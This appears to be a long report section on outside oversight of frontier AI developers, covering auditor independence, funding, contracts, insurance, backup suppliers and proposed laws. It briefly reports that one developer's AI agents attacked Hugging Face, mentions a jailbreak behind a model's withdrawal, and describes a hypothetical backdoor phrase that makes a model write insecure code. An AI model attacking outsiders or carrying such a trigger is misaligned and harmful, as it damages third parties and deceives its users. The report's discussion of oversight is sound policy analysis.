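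In a September 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially.

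Accenture is so large that losing one evaluation contract would probably do it little harm, but a customer should also ask what other business it does with Anthropic. A consulting firm could earn far more from helping companies install a developer's models than from evaluating the developer, which would give the firm good reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep such work strictly separate from their audits.

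Evidence from India shows how badly the auditee-pays model can work. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire their own auditors and submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

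In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Each factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

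Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, which is fairly small compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished them most severely.

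Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory did not choose or pay them. This suggests that the old rules led ordinary auditors to lie, and that replacing a few dishonest ones would not have fixed the problem.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which one mattered most. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from a randomized comparison. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the numbers. An inspector could check a developer's training data in a similar way, but two honest experts might disagree about whether the developer's managers take safety seriously.

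### How independent is METR?

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Since then, its reviews of developers have become some of the best-known outside checks in the industry, and critics have started to ask whether it is independent enough to do them.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. It reports that it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations that come from frontier developers' employees or are directed by them. Developers do let METR run their models without charge, which it describes as "significant free tokens". It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in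 its reports. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR should at least be able to survive financially without any one developer's goodwill.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that its office is in a research centre shared with some developers' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the same rules. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away METR's powers at any time.

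Other evaluators have similar ties to one another. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, is on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another forum member. The January audit proposal lists him as an author affiliated with AIUC. Bak-Coleman also traces much of the members' money to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many donors worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

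The Forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard omits recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers, is too lenient about family and friends, and doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. It gives the deliberately absurd example of an invented evaluator who assesses his sister's company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. Evaluators do move between these organisations and developers, so a rule about job offers seems sensible.

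None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and a captured reviewer probably wouldn't have criticised Anthropic's risk report as openly as METR did. However, outsiders can't know what METR would have written if its staff had no friends at Anthropic. Its connections could also bias it in either direction, since friendships with developers' staff might make it more lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming results.

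METR's need for access is probably a more serious problem than its friendships. METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine the company's internal records again next year, so it has much the same reason to avoid offending Anthropic as an auditor who wants another contract. More donations wouldn't change this. Partnership on AI suggests that governments may have to act directly to secure access for assurers.

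Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has its own interest in how evaluators are judged, because it is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. Still, if a team with no links to METR could repeat the tests and get the same results, METR's personal ties would matter much less.

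METR's ties to Anthropic may already be enough to rule it out as an evaluator for some of Anthropic's rivals. Olson reports that several people with connections in Washington are thinking of starting their own evaluators. These might have fewer social ties to Anthropic but closer ties to politicians, or to companies that want Anthropic to fail.

### Would other ways of choosing and paying auditors work for AI?

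A shared fund could pay for audits, which would also solve the free-rider problem among customers. Menlo's estimates imply that frontier developers receive about $122 billion a year from businesses. A 0.1% levy on that would raise about $122 million, enough for more than 20 audits a year at $5 million each. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or business customers. They think insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they don't recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

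A shared fund makes auditors more independent only if the developers don't control it. If an industry association ran the fund and developers ran the association, an auditor would still have to please the developers to get more work. Developers could contribute all the money without causing this problem, as long as someone else chose the auditors.

Random assignment would take that choice away from developers, but it needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations were qualified to audit a frontier developer, each developer would soon get the same auditor again, and both would know it. Changing auditors often would also expose the developer's secrets to more people, and each new team would need time to learn how the company works. A public body could instead appoint an auditor for a fixed term of several years, during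 which the developer could not dismiss it.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They would have ruled out Bak-Coleman's imaginary job offer. But many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these people do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. They also suggest barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they examine.

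Accounting's limits on how much an auditor earns from one client would also be difficult to apply to AI. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. A specialist with no other income would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%, and fewer than seven developers may be willing to pay for thorough audits. Large accounting and consulting firms could meet the limit easily, but they would need outside experts on subjects such as biological weapons.

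A body that inspects auditors would address carelessness as well as conflicts of interest. The United States created one for financial audits, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, repeat some audits and revoke the credentials of auditors who do poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to stop either industry from controlling it.

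Such a body would have to check a larger share of the work than the inspectors did in Gujarat. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a second check, will escape detection only about one time in ten:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

An auditor who writes one dishonest report about a frontier developer would escape detection 80% of the time. There are so few developers that the inspectors could re-examine part of every audit. They would need the same access as the auditor, which only a new law could guarantee in most countries. Without such a law, customers and investors can still press developers to let a second evaluator repeat the most important tests.

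These remedies work best together. If an independent fund pays the auditor but the developer still chooses it, the developer can look for a lenient one. A randomly assigned auditor can still be lazy if nobody checks its work. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument about Gujarat, where, without unannounced checks, side payments could easily have undermined the effect of higher pay.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome than the cost. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. These organisations have probably grown since. But METR has placed six people at Anthropic, and placing six at each of seven developers would take 42,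 which is close to or above its entire staff in January.

University researchers could fill some of the gap, and Brundage and colleagues propose extra training and formal qualifications for them. Apollo Research similarly hopes, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), that evaluators will model themselves on larger, well-established industries. Expanding the field too fast is also risky, as the dispute over "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports shows. If a law required every developer to reach AAL-2 next year, some auditors would probably copy one another's reports to meet the deadline.

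Existing professions could start with the questions that matter most to business customers, such as whether a developer keeps its promises about their data. Accountants and security testers already know how to trace data through a company, check who can open it and confirm that staff delete it on time. With access to training records and some help from AI specialists, they could check those promises well before there are enough experts to judge whether the developer's next model might escape human control.

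## Can contracts, insurance or a second supplier take the place of oversight?

Without waiting for better auditors, a business can protect itself by negotiating its contract, buying insurance, keeping a second supplier ready, running an open-weight model or testing its supplier's models more thoroughly. These remedies can limit much of the commercial harm of depending on a frontier developer, but they help little with failures the customer never finds out about.

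### What do the standard contracts promise?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish standard terms for business customers that haven't negotiated their own. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and Google Cloud's terms of service (2025) set the same limit. OpenAI and Google have since updated these documents, but ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, still lists a 12-month limit in its summary of OpenAI's 2026 version.

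Standard terms that cap liability at a year's fees let an ordinary customer recover little. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, so a firm with 200 employees that bought everything from one developer would pay about $39,000 a year. If a fault in the model cost that firm $500,000, it could recover at most 8% of the loss, even if it proved the developer was to blame. The standard terms also generally rule out claims for lost profits.

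OpenAI's 2025 agreement is somewhat more generous than Anthropic's. It removes the limit for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. It also lets customers claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality promises, but the 12-month limit still applies to the total.

Developers have a fair argument for such limits. A company that charges $39,000 can't insure every decision its customer makes with the model, and the customer is better placed to check an invoice before sending it. The argument is much weaker for a break-in at the developer's data centre, which the customer cannot prevent.

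All three companies offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims, meaning they promise to defend a customer who is sued and pay the damages. If a photographer claims that a model copied a picture, for example, the developer may have to pay, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and its models' output.

The exceptions are wide, however. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection for output that the customer has modified or combined with another company's products, which businesses routinely do. Preview models are also risky to build on, because OpenAI excludes them from its indemnities and Google Cloud (2026) limited its extra cover to generally available versions of models such as Gemini.

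None of these indemnities covers a customer whose chatbot gives harmful advice or whose agent deletes the wrong files. As agents spread, developers are making it clearer that customers carry this risk. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for whatever its Dots personal agents do on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended customers' duty to compensate it to breaches involving AI agents in October.

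The contracts are more useful for protecting data, because they make OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises not to train on business customers' data enforceable. But a customer first has to discover that the developer broke its promise, and the main terms don't give the customer a right to send in its own auditor. OpenAI will provide its latest audit reports once a year on request, and Anthropic offers its SOC 2 Type II reports through an online compliance centre. European law gives customers some rights to audit suppliers that process personal data for them, but those rights don't cover how a developer tests its models or decides to release them.

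| Term | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic (November 2026) | Google Cloud (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Evidence from audits | Reports once a year on request | Reports from its compliance centre | In a separate data addendum |
| Use of customers' data | No product improvement without consent | No training | Only as the data addendum allows |
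| Notice of a new list price | 14 days | 30 days | None for cloud services |

Disputes with OpenAI or Anthropic go to arbitration, which is usually private, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If a fault cost each of 1,000 customers $2,000, few would start a case over that amount, so the developer might never pay for the $2 million of damage. Other customers would learn much less from a private case than from a public trial.

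Large buyers can negotiate better terms than the standard ones. Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* includes agreements in which Google promised at least 36 months' notice before ending a key service, three times its standard period. A bank with similar bargaining power could ask a frontier developer for a higher limit on damages after a data breach, prompt reports of security incidents and access to outside reviewers' full findings. The last two would make oversight part of the contract, but the bank would still need competent reviewers.

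### How much warning do customers get?

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. According to the dates in its *Model deprecations*, customers had about six months' notice of two of the five rounds of retirements announced in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days' notice of each of the five rounds announced in 2026. Anthropic also publishes an earliest likely retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Customers of Fable 5.2, for example, can plan on keeping it until November 2027, although Anthropic calls the dates tentative.

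OpenAI has recently given more notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three months' notice for a version of GPT-4o that shut down in February 2026, and OpenAI gave six months' notice for several image models that shut down in December.

Google's standard terms require it to give 12 months' notice before it ends a service, unless it offers a "materially similar" replacement. Google could probably argue that a newer Gemini model qualifies. It can also end a cloud customer's whole agreement with 30 days' notice, as Anthropic can.

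Customers who buy a model through another company also need to track that company's retirement dates. Amazon sets its own for the Claude models on its Bedrock service. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using either of two older Claude models would fail after that day. A small business that built such a workflow a year earlier might not remember which model it chose.

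If OpenAI makes its service materially worse, it must tell customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to test a replacement. A customer that promised to spend a minimum amount should also settle in advance whether it would still owe the rest if it left, because leaving usually makes that amount due at once.

Contracts offered customers almost no protection when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's terms let it suspend any service the law forbids it to provide, with no liability for customers' losses. This may be one reason Legion LegalTech sued the government instead of its supplier.

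### Why are insurers wary of AI?

An insurer starts by estimating how often a customer will suffer a loss and how large it will be. If a business has a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million through an AI error, its expected loss is $20,000 a year. The insurer might charge $30,000 a year to cover that loss, its costs, its profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong.

Expected losses from AI are hard to estimate. A motor insurer has decades of claims to learn from, but AI claims from 2024 involve models that developers have mostly retired. An AI insurer also can't easily tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of its customers have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss and half have a 5% chance. If it adds $10,000 per customer for costs and profit and charges everyone the same, the price is $40,000. At its own level of risk, a careful business should pay only $20,000, so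 it may well decide to go without insurance.

Assurance could lower premiums for careful businesses. If an $8,000 assessment proved that a business was careful and cut its premium by $20,000, the business would gladly pay for it. Partnership on AI expects insurance and assurance to eventually strengthen each other in a "virtuous circle". But it doesn't think insurance can start the process, because insurers can't offer the discount until they have assessments they trust. It points out that assurance already lacks many of the things that would help AI insurance grow.

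Insurers also worry that many customers could suffer a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 2% chance of losing $1 million each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year and will almost never get more than 35. Its $30 million in premiums would cover the expected $20 million in claims. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one fault could harm them all, the insurer might go decades without a claim and then owe $1 billion in one year.

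Some insurers have responded to the risk from a concentrated AI market by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Other policies don't mention AI, so a business may not learn whether it has cover until it makes a claim.

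A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. AIUC, which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme, insures AI agents. There are no known reliable public figures on how many businesses have bought such policies or how often the policies have paid out.

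Even a good policy would leave large gaps. Partnership on AI expects insurance mainly to cover legal liability, or what a business owes others. A retailer could then claim if its chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, but not for sales lost because its supplier retired a model. Policies for lost income usually pay only after physical damage or a computer failure, and they often exclude shutdowns ordered by a government.

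Insurers could still become useful overseers. An insurer with hundreds of customers using the same model has a strong financial reason to find out how the developer tests it. But the insurer, like any other outsider, needs the developer's permission to examine that testing.

### What does it take to switch to a second supplier?

In EY's December survey, many executives liked the idea of a second supplier, and most large companies in the a16z survey were already trying or using several. But a company that uses Claude for coding and GPT for customer service may have no replacement ready for either job.

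Suppose a bank uses Claude to draft replies to complaints and wants one of OpenAI's models as a backup. It first needs a test, perhaps 1,000 past complaints with replies that its staff approved. It then has to adjust its instructions, because wording that works with one model may work badly with another. Engineers must connect the new model to the bank's customer records and limit which ones it can open. The bank's lawyers and security team have to approve the supplier. The staff who check the drafts also need practice with the new model, since they have learned to spot Claude's usual mistakes and the backup will make different ones.

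Customers face some of this work even if they stay with one developer. Programmers used to set a value called temperature to control how varied a model's answers were. Anthropic removed that setting and two related ones from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so software that still sends them after moving to that version gets an error.

The backup also needs regular upkeep. If both developers release a model every two months, the bank faces about a dozen rounds of testing a year. It can keep the work manageable by always sending perhaps 5% of its complaints to the backup, so that staff notice problems before an emergency. But splitting its business may cost it a volume discount, and two companies will hold its customers' data.

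A second supplier also protects the bank less than it might expect if both suppliers can fail for the same reason. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year:

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours

But if a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, the bank will lose both for at least 17 hours a year. It can reduce this risk by checking where each model runs and buying the two through different cloud providers.

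A second supplier's model may make some of the same mistakes as the first, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal also worked on GPT-5.5. Customers could switch to GPT-5.5 in June because the government hadn't applied the same standard to OpenAI. A supplier from another country would reduce the risk from US government action, but the customer would then also depend on another government.

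A second supplier gives a customer some power over the first. A developer that knows its customers can leave within a week has good reason to keep its prices down and its service reliable. It has much less reason to improve its internal security or its safety tests, because customers can't easily compare these.

### Do open-weight models give customers more control?

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send the developer any data, and the model can't change or disappear unless the customer replaces it. Running a model this way is therefore the most complete protection against many of the harms of depending on a developer, including the short model lifespans that Gartner criticised.

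The cost saving is less certain, because the cheapest way to use an open model is often to buy access from a hosting company. Suppose a business rents a machine with eight AI chips for $20 an hour, or about $14,600 a month. The same money would buy about 21 billion tokens at the average closed-model price of $0.70 per million, so a business that uses fewer than that a month would save money by staying with the closed model. A hosting company can charge much less than $0.70 because it shares its machines among many customers, but the business must then trust it with its data.

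A customer that runs its own model also takes over work that a frontier developer would do. It must install security updates, add safeguards, watch for misuse and keep the system running at night. If researchers discover a flaw in the model, the customer has to learn about it and fix it. Usually, no one else will pay for the customer's defence if somebody sues it over copyright.

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. The gap hardly matters for sorting emails or extracting dates from contracts, but it can matter a great deal for long programming tasks. A sensible compromise is to use an open model for routine work and as an emergency backup, and to pay for a frontier model where the business has measured an advantage.

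Most of the best open models come from Chinese start-ups, Olson reports, and this worries some customers. A model on a company's own machines can't send anything to China if the company blocks its internet access, so the concern about data is often overstated. Sending prompts to the Chinese developer's own API is riskier. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem, because a developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code when its input contains a particular phrase, and a customer would have little chance of finding the phrase by testing. An American developer could do the same, but the customer may consider a Chinese company more exposed to pressure from its government.

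The law could also change. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and Olson suggests that an attempt to control AI could lead to broader restrictions on Chinese models. A downloaded model would still work after a ban, but most companies would have to stop using it. Olson thinks many American businesses might revolt against a ban, which could make the government hesitate.

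Published parameters let outside researchers test a model without asking permission, which makes some oversight easier. But they don't show what the developer's own tests found or which problems its staff chose to ignore.

### How much can a business learn from its own tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for checking that a model's output suits their purpose, so a business has to do some testing whatever other protection it buys. Good tests also make the other remedies more useful, because the business can use them to check whether a backup is ready, whether an open model is good enough, and whether a supplier's latest change has caused damage.

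Sample size matters more than many businesses realise. Suppose an insurer's staff check 200 randomly chosen claim summaries a day. The model normally gets 2% wrong, or about four a day, and a hidden change doubles the rate to 4%. If the insurer raises an alarm when it finds ten or more errors in a day, false alarms will be rare, but it has only just over a one in four chance of catching the change on any given day. If it instead counts errors over ten days and raises an alarm at 60, it has about a 99% chance of catching the change.

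Checking 200 summaries at two minutes each would take one person nearly seven hours. The insurer could have a second model check them first, but that model might make the same mistakes, so staff should still read a sample.

Developers' terms also limit how aggressively customers may test their models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering. A business that wants to test whether attackers could break a model's safeguards should therefore get permission first, although it can freely test safeguards it built itself.

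No matter how good its tests are, a customer can only check the answers it receives, not how the developer handles data or runs its own experiments. Hugging Face could have tested OpenAI's public models every day and still had no warning that OpenAI's agents would attack it.

### Which harms do these remedies leave uncovered?

The table assumes standard contract terms and an open-weight model that the customer runs on its own machines. "Partly" means that a remedy makes the harm less likely, shortens it or pays for some of the loss. A customer that combines several remedies can protect itself fairly well against most commercial harms, such as price rises and withdrawn models. No remedy in the table stops a developer from neglecting its safety checks or shows customers that it has. If a developer loses control of its agents, an insurer at best pays for some of the resulting losses.

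| Harm | Contract | Insurance | Second supplier | Open-weight model | In-house testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer leaks or misuses data | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Developer becomes a competitor | No | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Price rises | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Developer withdraws a model | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Model changes without notice | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
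| Government cuts off access | No | Rarely | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Developer's agents attack outsiders | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Developer neglects its safety checks | No | No | No | No | No |

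## How does business demand influence laws and industry bodies?

Business customers seem to have had little influence on the plans for outside checks that American lawmakers and AI developers put forward in 2026. Large buyers could insist on a check until it became normal practice, business groups could lobby for a law, or developers could invite outside checks to win customers. All of this probably happens to some extent, but developers mostly justified their plans by citing break-ins and the speed of AI research, and the plans deal with catastrophes much better than with the everyday failures that affect customers.

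### Who would check the developers?

Four plans got most of the attention. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Three days later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, called for rivals to test one another's models (李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*).

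| Plan | Who chooses the evaluator? | What would it see? | What follows a failed test? | What would customers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | Unredacted records, systems and staff | A written plan for repairs, and a ban if catastrophe is imminent | A redacted report at least every six months |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body does the testing, with government help | The model, up to 30 days before release | No ban at first; later, no release in the US | Probably only whether the model passed |
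| Amodei's embedded evaluators | The developer | Much of what an employee sees | No automatic penalty | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Musk's testing by rivals | Nobody, since rivals do it | The model, through an API | Rivals raise the alarm | Whatever rivals make public |

Others agree with parts of these plans. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also wants a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that can block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers a US-led international forum, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, that certifies countries and companies.

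### How would the FRONTIER Act work?

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place heavier duties on bigger companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety policy and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the policy. A developer with a weak policy could pass this audit easily. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its policy and safeguards are good enough.

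News reports often call these assessors embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, says the bill requires developers to embed outsiders in their development work. The bill's section on assessors requires continuing assessment and prompt access to whatever the assessor reasonably needs, but it doesn't require the assessor to work inside the company every day.

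Suppose an assessor finds that a developer monitors its agents too weakly. The assessor sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a more favorable version first. The developer has 14 days to say in writing what it will do, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must send the department a summary with the assessor's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report.

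The section leaves officials to write rules on when a developer must make repairs. A developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the department can be fined up to $1 million a day. If the assessor believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The suspension order must include the conditions for lifting it, which would help customers plan if they could see them.

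The bill also protects assessors from most lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse the work, since one claim could bankrupt it. But a business that lost millions after relying on a careless report would have no claim against the assessor. The main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a licence.

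If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, customers might have to wait until late 2028 or 2029 for the largest developers' first assessment reports. Officials would have until about September 2027 to write the licensing rules. The developers could then wait a year after the first assessor with room for a client got its licence.

The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If this bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

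### What are the weaknesses of the developers' own plans?

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers, is funded by them and is supervised by the government. The body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. It would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or get around safeguards. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones.

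Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

FINRA's record gives critics reason to worry that it is too lenient. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding misconduct because it advises law firms that bring and defend securities cases, but the lack of any restricted brokers is striking regardless of the source.

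Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026 and said the other leading developers broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it, Rubio-Licht reports. No launch was publicly known by early December.

Amodei's plan is the only one of the four that a developer has started to carry out. Anthropic committed to it in September without waiting for its rivals, and the first evaluators it named were METR and Accenture. Their job includes checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, calls the access permanent, but Amodei called it "ongoing", and no law stops Anthropic from ending the access.

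By November the evaluators had begun work, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a law requiring them at every frontier developer. Amodei also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Such an accord gives customers less assurance than a law, because a developer can sign it and still decide how much to disclose.

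Musk's plan would be the quickest to start. Before releasing a model, a developer would let its rivals run their own tests on it through an API. Musk compares this to proofreading, since writers stop noticing their own mistakes. He wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to take part. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, he had already suggested in July that developers talk every few weeks about safety problems, with the government stepping in only as a last resort.

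Rival developers have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a strong motive to look for them. They also profit if a competitor's launch is late, so they might exaggerate what they find. Or they might go easy on one another, because the company whose model they criticize will later test theirs. Musk would address a separate worry, that testers would copy the model, by checking the records of what they did. Testers with only API access would also learn little about the company behind the model.

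Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants agreed ways to measure risk, failed tests reported to someone outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Of the four plans, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this. Hassabis's proposed body could go further by blocking releases, but only after Congress or the government gave it that power.

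### Did business customers bring these plans about?

Several plans for outside checks on AI appeared after many businesses wanted better evidence about it, but that sequence doesn't show that business demand led to the plans. Stronger signs of influence would be a tender that required an evaluator before any developer had hired one, a clause that lawmakers changed because a business group objected, or a developer saying it accepted outside checks because of its customers.

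The conditions that companies set for doing business with them can become law. In 2004 the major payment card companies agreed on a common security standard, which shops had to follow to accept cards. Nevada later wrote that standard into state law by name. Customer demand also made SOC 2 reports routine.

Nothing similar has happened with the safety practices of frontier developers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, urged financial, health-care and life sciences firms, three of the largest groups of AI buyers, to take the lead. This suggests that these firms had not already made outside checks a condition of sale.

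The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that also covered education, research and the workforce. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). About six weeks later, its sponsors introduced the shorter bill. They may have been responding to the objections, or they may have thought a short bill had a better chance of passing.

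According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the sponsors also say that national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. A bank that operates in 50 states would probably welcome that, as would OpenAI, which has to follow the rules itself. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company publicly supports the bill. When business customers and AI developers want the same thing, it is hard to tell how much influence each has.

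Amodei gives the best evidence that market pressure can change what developers do, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers.

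This first-hand account is mainly about recruits, and it comes from a chief executive who benefits if people believe it. Amodei had different reasons for inviting evaluators in. In September he said he wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Musk also cited the attack. Olson reports that investors expected Anthropic to sell shares worth about $100 billion. Buyers of those shares may care about outside checks as much as customers do.

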